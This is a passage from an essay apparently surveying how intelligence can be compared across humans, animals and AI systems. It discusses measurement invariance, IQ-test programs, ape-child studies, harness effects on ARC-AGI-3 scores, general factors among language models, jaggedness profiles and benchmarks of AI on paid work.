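Alexander suggests comparing agents without adding up scores. He treats each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A win by 10,000 points counts the same as a win by a fraction of a point. He defends this by observing that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

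With finitely many environments, Arrow's theorem rules out a fair method of this kind. But the theorem does not apply to an infinite number of voters, and Alexander uses a result from 1972 by Kirman and Sondermann, who worked out which methods are then possible. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, a list of the groups of environments whose agreement decides the result. It must satisfy four rules:

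- The empty group does not win.
- A winning group still wins if more environments join it.
- If two groups win, the environments that belong to both also win.
- Of any group and the group of all remaining environments, one wins.

The third rule prevents circles like the one in which A, B and C each beat one rival and lost to the other. If A beats B on one winning group of environments and B beats C on another, then A beats C on every environment that belongs to both groups. Under this rule, those shared environments also form a winning group, so A beats C overall.

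With three environments, the rules make one of them a dictator. If none could win alone, every pair would have to win, including the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 1 and 3. But environment 1 is the only one in both pairs, so by the third rule it would win alone after all. With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters have no dictator, and mathematicians call these free.

Given any one free ultrafilter, every two agents have a definite order or an exact tie, so the ranking premise of the job test is true. But no finite group of environments can decide that order, for much the same reason that one of three environments had to be a dictator. A could therefore do better than B at every job anyone has ever held and still rank below B. The ranking depends only on how they do across an infinite series of environments, almost none of which either will ever encounter.

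If A wins in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones, their ranking depends on which of these two groups the ultrafilter contains, and nothing about A or B determines that. A different ultrafilter can reverse the order. Mathematicians have also proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give a concrete example of one, so we could never use this method to compare two real agents.

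Alexander accepts all this. He thinks different sets of voters might measure different kinds of intelligence. He wanted to prove general facts about comparisons, such as that some kinds of team are more intelligent if their members are. He assumes that an agent always responds to the same history in the same way and does not change from one environment to the next, so he says his method isn't really suitable for human beings, who get better or worse with practice.

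### Competence in a context

All these proposals treat intelligence as something an agent keeps from one environment to another. Barack and Jaegle (2022) disagree in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other people.

Barack and Jaegle compare intelligence to the disposition of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket to light a bulb. No one or two of these parts can light a bulb without the rest, so the disposition belongs only to the whole system. Similarly, an agent that performs a task well in a suitable setting usually does much worse outside it. They infer that the agent alone never had the disposition to succeed. They conclude that intelligence depends on context, is particular to each task and is "incommensurable among agents",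 meaning that there is no common measure of it across agents.

This reasoning would be wrong if it ruled out all comparisons between agents, because we can compare agents in the same environment. Nobody can swim without water, so by the same argument the disposition to swim belongs to a swimmer in a pool, but we can still find out which of two swimmers is faster by putting them in the same pool. We can also compare batteries by connecting them in turn to the same wire and socket. Similarly, people compare colleagues who share an office, a manager and a set of tools, and these comparisons are often quite reliable.

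A defender could reply that such a comparison holds only in that context, and the order can indeed change in another. A nine-volt battery lights a nine-volt bulb much better than a 1.5-volt battery does, but it will burn out a 1.5-volt bulb. Yet each battery has a voltage before anyone connects it, and that voltage explains both results. So even if performance depends on context, that doesn't show that agents have no comparable properties of their own. To find out whether they have any that deserve the name "intelligence", we would need to see how the same agents perform in many shared contexts. Among people, the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests are some evidence that they do.

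Barack and Jaegle's argument is more useful as a warning about comparisons between people and AI systems, which rarely share a context that suits both. B works with colleagues, habits and software that developed around people. If A does worse than B in B's office, or B does worse than A in a data centre, we learn only how they compare in a context that suits one of them.

### Realism and pluralism

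Oldenburg and colleagues trace disagreements like these to assumptions that researchers seldom state. The realists and pluralists they describe differ on three questions:

| Question | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One universal process, which different systems carry out more or less well | Several processes with no common measure |
| How can we understand it? | By discovering principles that hold for every system | By studying each process in the setting where it developed |
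| Can we rank different kinds of system? | Yes, by how closely they approach the universal process | No, because no standard applies to them all |

Realists can answer the desert ant example by saying that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different methods. Pluralists reply that "planning a route" is an observer's description of what the ant does, and that the ant itself faces no such problem. Similarly, when larger AI models improve steadily on many tests, realists see progress towards one general ability, while pluralists see a series of improvements on particular tests.

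A formula can't settle this dispute. Legg and Hutter's sum gives every agent a number whether or not its successes come from a single process, much as a decathlon produces a winner without showing that running and throwing depend on one ability. Also, not everyone who proposes a measure is clearly on one side. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Chollet's test of abstract reasoning as an example of realism, but Chollet rejects an absolute scale and says that any measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks.

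Realism doesn't guarantee the ranking premise either. As Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, a realist believes there is a best way to turn computing resources into performance, but can accept that different systems are best under different limits on those resources. Two such systems need not fall on a single scale.

They also describe positions in between, on which one system can be more intelligent than another at a particular task. Someone who took this view would call A more intelligent at routine claims and B more intelligent at disputed ones, but would need a further reason to call either more intelligent without qualification.

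## Can the same tests compare humans, animals and AI systems?

Testers can give a person and an AI system the same questions without first agreeing on what intelligence is. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report", for example, compared the model's exam results with the range of human scores. A score of 90% on a test means the same number of right answers for both. But we can also use a person's score to guess what else that person can do, and the same guess may be wrong for an AI system.

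### Measurement invariance

Suppose a school gives all its pupils a reasoning test in English. Some grew up speaking English, and others started learning it last year. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out a standard model from psychology that applies to such a test:

X = α + λ × ξ + ε

X is the pupil's score, and ξ is their reasoning ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. A pupil of average ability can expect a score of α, each extra standard deviation of ability adds λ points, and ε is random error.

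Suppose λ is 10 for everyone, but α is 50 for the native speakers and 30 for the newcomers, who misread some of the questions. A newcomer whose ability is one standard deviation above average can expect a score of 30 + 10 = 40. A native speaker half a standard deviation below average can expect 50 − 5 = 45. The test ranks pupils correctly within each group, but it puts the weaker of these two pupils ahead.

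A test has measurement invariance if this kind of error cannot happen. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychologist William Meredith, agents with the same amount of the trait must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is an amount of the trait and g is a group. The school's test fails because a newcomer and a native speaker of equal ability have expected scores 20 points apart.

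The groups can also differ in λ. If λ is 10 in one group and 0 in another, the test measures reasoning only in the first group, although both groups get scores. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers fit the model to each group separately and check whether α and λ match. With AI, some of the clearest failures of this check come from personality questionnaires. These usually include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Among people, scores on the ordinary and reversed items correlated at −.69 to −.82, as expected. Among the models, the correlations were +.61 to +.81,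 meaning that models that agreed more with the ordinary items also agreed more with the reversed ones.

The averages can hide this. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both items, the scorer reverses the second 4 to a 2, and the average is 3. Most people's averages are also close to 3, the middle of the scale, so the model looks like a person with a moderate personality.

This evidence is about personality. Ability tests may transfer better than questionnaires, because a model can't solve an arithmetic problem by agreeing with it. Strict invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* notes that some researchers reject it as a requirement, and that a well-known index of human values fails it even when we compare people in different countries. If we threw out every test that falls short, we would lose many comparisons between humans as well. A more reasonable rule is that the more differently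 a test works in two groups, the less we can learn about the trait from a difference in their scores.

### A program that scored above 100 on IQ tests

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines. The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question. If it found "next" and "sequence", for example, it checked whether the numbers followed one of a few common patterns, such as adding a fixed amount or multiplying by one. To find two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", it could try one possibility after another until it reached "de". It used a list of 25,143 words for this, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012).

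The program took twelve IQ tests and scored above 100, the human average, on eight of them. Its best score was 112.5, its worst was 59, and its mean was 96.27. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by rewriting most of the questions in a form it could read. It couldn't process pictures, so for a picture question with n possible answers they gave it 1/n of a mark, which is what guessing would earn on average.

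The program could only answer a few types of test question, and even a small change in a question's wording could make it fail. Unlike the program, a person who scores 107 probably has a slightly larger vocabulary than average, learns a new card game a little faster and follows a complicated story a little better.

Because human abilities are correlated, a tester can ask people about number patterns and learn something about their other abilities. Sanghi and Dowe built a program that could answer the test questions but lacked the other abilities. In the model, λ was well above 0 for the people who normally took the tests but close to 0 for programs like this one.

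The program's best and worst test scores differed by 53.5 points, or more than three and a half standard deviations. A person whose IQ varied that much between tests would be very unusual. Sanghi and Dowe also observed that the program did well on mathematics and logic and badly on language and general knowledge, while people often show the opposite pattern.

Unlike this program, current language models were not written to answer IQ questions, and they can do many other things. Their scores are therefore better evidence of broad ability than the program's were. But we know about their breadth from testing them on many different tasks, and we could not have learned about it from an IQ score alone.

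### Performance and competence

The Perl program got right answers without having the ability the tests were meant to measure. An agent can also have an ability and fail to show it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

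Firestone's main examples come from studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them a puppet show in which an object floated in the air, they stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if it surprised them. Babies may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall.

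Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because their throats cannot make the right sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with human children and taught him American Sign Language, which does not require speech. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

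Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, and describes three ways to make them:

- Give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several such programs and then looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered pictures looked more like dogs to people too, at least when they saw them only briefly.
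- Give people a machine's limitation. Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But these programs must choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "stripes on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but below a certain size their accuracy suddenly collapses. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually. However, they had been looking at pieces that suited people. When Funke and colleagues let the programs' own results determine the pieces, their accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

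These studies used image-recognition programs that are now old, but the methods apply just as well to newer systems. The methods do not always remove the difference between people and programs. Kim and colleagues trained nine programs to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone regards this as a real difference in ability.

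The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone who believes in an agent's competence can blame every failure on the test. It is useful only if we can say which obstacle caused the failure and what would happen without it. Blaming babies' failures on poor hand control led to a testable prediction. So did blaming chimpanzees' failures on the shape of their throats, but that prediction turned out to be wrong.

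### Apes and children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half to test whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes. If so, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on all kinds of tasks. If humans instead have special skills for learning from one another, the children should have been ahead mainly on social tasks.

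Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities and work out causes. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, communicate with the experimenter and work out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the average share of correct responses for each domain and some individual tasks.

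| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward after a toy or cup disappears from view | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Following a reward when its container changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
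| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Across the two domains, the children dominate the chimpanzees, because they did equally well on physical tasks and better on social ones. Across the individual tasks, neither group dominates, because the chimpanzees were significantly better at three of the 16. One of those three was using a stick, which each participant attempted only once. Whether one species dominates another can therefore depend on how finely the tester divides the same results.

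The uneven pattern counts against the idea that humans differ from apes only by having more general intelligence, but the degree of unevenness is less certain. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list this study among nine that they think compared apes and children unfairly. The children lived in families where people pointed at things all day, while most of the apes had no such early experience. The two groups were also recruited differently, and the apes, aged 3 to 21, took the tests behind mesh or a window in a sanctuary, while each child had a parent in the room.

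Two of the apes in an earlier study had grown up in human surroundings. When Leavens compared only those two with the children, the apes and children were about equally good at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that the usual gap on such tasks may come partly from experience. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* likewise reports that chimpanzees deprived during their first two years did worse on a learning task as adults than those raised by their mothers.

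Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans had designed and run their tests, but replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no clear difference between apes dealing with a human and apes dealing with another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament, so nerves probably don't explain why the apes did worse. These are good answers to the worry about who ran the tests, but they don't address the objection about upbringing, which mainly affects the social tasks, where the gap was largest.

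The same task may also measure different abilities in different species. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes a study in which 185 young children and 55 chimpanzees did nine tasks intended to measure working memory, self-control and attention switching. The scores could not show whether one, two or three underlying abilities explained the results in either group. Until researchers know that, they can compare the two species on each task but can't be sure what a difference in total scores means.

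### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The games are meant to measure how well an agent learns something new, in the spirit of Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every one of them.

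In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference was mainly due to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Each game takes many separate requests to the model. The Standard harness lets the model write notes for itself and decide which to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also makes the model's earlier hidden reasoning available at the next request, and it condenses long exchanges so that the model can keep using earlier work.

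The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows results for four of the six settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching Astra to the Provider Adapter harness added about 36 points. The effort setting hardly mattered in that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better there with no extra reasoning than it did in the other harness with the maximum.

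The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same conditions. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare Astra with people, because a human player remembers why they tried the last move and doesn't have to rely on a page of notes between turns. Following Firestone, we could check this by restricting people to such notes and seeing how far their results fell.

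The lower score is still informative, because an agent that works only from its own notes has to choose what to record for later, and Astra often seems to have chosen badly. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But someone who saw only the 62.7% might have concluded that Astra could not work out the remaining games, and the other result shows that it nearly always could.

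ARC Prize also counted actions, and with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. If anything, the comparison favours people, because the median includes only players who finished the level. This is serious evidence against the view that people always learn new things from less experience than AI does.

However, neither score accounts for what Astra learned before the games began. Its training may have included far more games and puzzles than any person has seen, which would lower its score under Chollet's formula. The action count also excludes thinking, so an agent that considers a thousand possibilities before each move looks as efficient as one that sees the answer at once.

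The games are also much more orderly than most of life. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. We can't tell even from a score of 99.9% whether the model could choose a sensible goal when nobody had built one into the situation.

### A general factor among AI models

Tests may work better for ranking AI models against each other than for comparing them with people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, much as Spearman had among schoolchildren. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on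 10 standard AI tests and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports an even higher figure, 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical for sets of human tests. But he warns that AI models are not like a random sample of people. Companies build each model to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything.

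A difference between generations of models can by itself produce a strong correlation between two tests. Suppose a company's old models average 40 on both tests and its new models average 80. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5. In a sample with equal numbers of old and new models, each generation's average is 20 points from the overall average of 60, which gives the two tests a shared variance of 400. The variance within each generation adds 25, for a total of 425, so the correlation is 400/425, or .94. Yet among models of the same generation, knowing one score would not help us predict the other.

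Krakauer therefore looked at shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, so progress over several years is not the whole explanation. The share fell to 80% in the following months and to 64% from September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. This could mean models have started to specialise, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

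Epoch AI, a research organisation, also summarises models with one number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index has to compare models that never took the same tests, because benchmarks become too easy and testers replace them. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and then looks for the values that best fit the known scores. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

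A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score about 73%. Old and new models can share a scale as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The zero point is a convention, since adding 10 to every capability (C) and every difficulty (D) would not change the predictions.

### Why this factor does not rank people

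A person's scores on the same benchmarks can place them on the models' scale only if the benchmarks have the same difficulties and slopes for people as for models, which is again measurement invariance. We cannot establish this from the models' scores, however well one factor explains them.

Suppose three models take a test of factual recall and a test of keeping a project on track for a month. The first model scores 60 on recall and 10 on the project, the second scores 80 and 20, and the third scores 90 and 25. These scores lie on a straight line, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. A person then scores 50 on recall and 90 on the project. The table shows the weighted totals.

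| Weight on recall | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 50 | 57.5 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 68 | 77 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 74 | 83.5 | 54 |

Changing the weights never changes the order of the models, because each one matches or beats the one before on every test, but it can put the person first, third or last. A statistician who had studied only the models would have had no reason to worry about the weights.

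Benchmarks often weight subjects arbitrarily. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Averaging over questions counts law almost six times as much as chemistry. This may matter little when one model is better than another in every subject, but it could matter a lot when we compare a model with a chemist.

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor a factor of achievement, because the tests mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If Ilić and Gignac are right, the factor reflects skill more than learning ability.

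### Measuring jaggedness

If one number can't place a model among people, we can compare it with them one task at a time. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do this. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

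They treat any z above 3 as 3, and any z below −3 as −3, so that one extreme result does not outweigh the others. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is their jaggedness index, J. A model that is equally far ahead of people at everything, or equally far behind, has a J of 0.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-3.

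| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z for mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z for visual puzzles | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the human average in mathematics but well below it on the puzzles. Its successor scored above the human average on both, and J fell by about 0.6 because the successor had improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

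Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The human comparison groups also differ. The mathematics average comes from people they describe as experts, so a z of 0 in mathematics is much more impressive than a z of 0 on the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores would look uneven, with a z of 2.50 for mathematics and 1.57 for the puzzles, which gives a J of 0.47. That unevenness would come from how people's scores are spread, since the model could not improve on either test.

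The choice of tasks matters too. Some researchers take their list from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) does this, and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Such a list is short and has decades of research behind it, but Morris and colleagues warn that it may leave out important skills that people don't have. If no human can do a task, everyone scores 0, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula gives no result.

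This supports a common reply to the charge that AI is jagged, which is that human abilities look even only because humans chose the tests. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". On their definition, the average human has a z of 0 on every task and therefore a J of 0, no matter how uneven human abilities are. If the average language model were the standard instead, humans would appear jagged, with poor recall of facts and unusual skill at walking across a room.

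Individual people have uneven profiles even when their scores are measured against other people's. If each test again has a loading of .7 on g and the specific parts are independent, the difference between a person's z-scores on two tests has a standard deviation of about 1.01. Roughly one person in 14 would then have a J of 0.91 or more on two tests, but only about one in 350 would reach 1.50. On this rough comparison, the older Gemini model's profile would be very unusual for a human, and the newer one's only slightly unusual.

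So the reply is right that "jagged" describes a difference from people and not simply a defect in the model. But the difference still matters, because an employer who assumes that a system good at hard mathematics can also do easy puzzles will make costly mistakes, whether we call the system or people uneven.

A more recent gap was larger and closed faster. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. With the Standard harness, the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people can solve. It did not get past the first level of one game, but it completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. Part of the gap was therefore a matter of performance in Firestone's sense. The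 newer model Astra was also much better under the same conditions, reaching 62.7% with the Standard harness by September.

The gaps have narrowed a great deal on both sets of puzzles, but these are among the best-known tests on which AI did badly. As Krakauer points out, companies try to improve their models' scores on such tests. Weaknesses that no popular benchmark measures may be shrinking more slowly.

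## What do tests of AI on real jobs measure?

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with what he called the employment test. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily ..." (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*).

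Nilsson held that human-level AI would have to be able to do most paid work, and he wanted to measure progress by the share of jobs that machines could do. His test has the advantage of showing partial progress, while a machine either passes or fails the Turing test. An employer can also check whether a shop's accounts add up, whereas the judge in a Turing test can only decide whether a machine seems human. The blogger amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, thinks the key question is now whether AI can hold down a job, not whether it can think. People who deny on principle that a machine could think may still agree about whether it did the accounts.

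MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Nilsson later asked only for the potential to automate economically important jobs, so a machine can pass the employment test without actually replacing workers. It could pass the test for therapist even if every client insisted on a human. But it would need a body for many jobs. Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) samples an American list of more than 1,500 jobs, and the sample includes dishwasher and roofer's helper as well as geographer and paralegal.

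Unlike the job test, the employment test compares a machine with the whole workforce. Nobody can do all 1,500 jobs, and most adults could do only a small share of them without further training. A machine that could do 20% of them would fail at the rest but could still do far more jobs than any human. The share of jobs a machine can do measures how much of a society's work it could take over, not whether it is smarter than a particular person.

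### Three samples of paid work

Researchers have since tested AI on large samples of paid work, though in smaller units than a whole job. OpenAI's test, GDPval, consists of single deliverables such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew on their own work to write its 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

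*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects. The researchers bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the website Upwork, along with the clients' instructions and files. They kept 240 projects, which had taken an average of 29 hours and cost $633 on average. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

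The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the test came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. (The figure of 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* came from an earlier count of 218 projects.)

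*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers many more occupations. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do. They kept tasks on which a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, and collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 models answered each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them, with 7 meaning just good enough to use without changes. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers that scored at least 7 rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in autumn 2025.

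| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI hands in | One deliverable | A complete freelance project | A written answer of up to 700 words |
| Time a human needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as a professional's work, and a client would accept it | A manager would accept it without changes |
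| Success rate | 74% (best model, February 2026) | 15.8% (best model, July 2026) | 60% (average of 41 models) |

### Why the figures differ so much

The gap between the first two tests appears even when the same model takes both. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a score of 2.5% on the freelance projects. OpenAI let the model reason for longer on GDPval, but that is unlikely to explain most of the nearly 70-point gap.

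The freelance projects take people about four times as long, but that probably explains little of the difference in scores. Mertens and colleagues found that when a task takes people ten times as long, the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)) where p is the chance of success, fall by 0.27. Going from 7 to 29 hours would therefore lower a score of 71% only to about 67%. For software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, they found a fall of 1.08, which would still leave a score of 56%. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on longer projects.

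Long projects also have more parts that can go wrong. If a 29-hour project consisted of four GDPval tasks, each with an independent 71% chance of success, a model would complete all four 25% of the time, which is still ten times GPT-5.2's actual result.

The kind of work probably matters more. Evaluators of the freelance projects inspect everything in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues left out work that is hard to judge that way, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see. Most of what remains is design, 3D modelling, video and sound. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, and the MIT study covers only text. Brand and Burnham point out that current models are generally worse with images and sound than with text. They also note that the agents had to use free substitutes for some professional design programs that did not run on their computers.

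Success rates also depend on the standard used. The 60% in the MIT study falls to 49.7% if an answer must be as good as an average worker's, and to 27% if it must be better, even though the models and their answers are the same. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 77.4%, but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The score presumably includes credit for partly correct work.

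Judges also differ in how thoroughly they check the work. For one freelance project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was supposed to open the files and check them as a client would, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Brand and Burnham say we know little about how GDPval's graders avoid judging by appearances. Two of those graders agreed only 71% of the time.

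Some of the progress on the freelance projects may come from giving the agents more resources. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50. We can't credit the whole improvement to the model, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

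### What the tests leave out

In all three studies, the AI receives the information it needs at the start and submits its work once, so it can't ask the client questions or make changes she requests. Workers, by contrast, often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its results got worse.

The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, tutoring and other work that involves dealing with clients, as well as work whose results take time to appear. GDPval excludes tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. It also counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by importance and frequency, so up to 40% of the work in an occupation it covers may be physical.

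In the MIT results, the models had their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair jobs, and their lowest, 49.8%, in legal work. These scores don't show that a language model is closer to replacing a boiler repairer than a paralegal, because Mertens and colleagues tested the models on the repairer's written tasks and left out the purely physical ones.

For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect even an AI with near-perfect scores on such tests to change how people work rather than automate entire professions. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking the AI's work.

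A low score can also make AI look less capable than a person, even though one person might score lower on the same test. Mazeika and colleagues explain that they measure AI against the combined specialities of many workers. The 240 projects fall into 23 categories. If the categories were equally large, a freelancer who did perfect work in one and none in the others would complete 1/23 of the projects, or about 4%. Fable 5 completed nearly four times as many. The freelancer would still be a much better choice for a client who needed work in her category, because she would get it right every time. The overall score doesn't show that the two have crossing profiles.

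### A case in which agents did most of the work and still failed

AI research is an important case because AI companies hope to automate it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The agents could search the web but could not find the answers there. Each paper's authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

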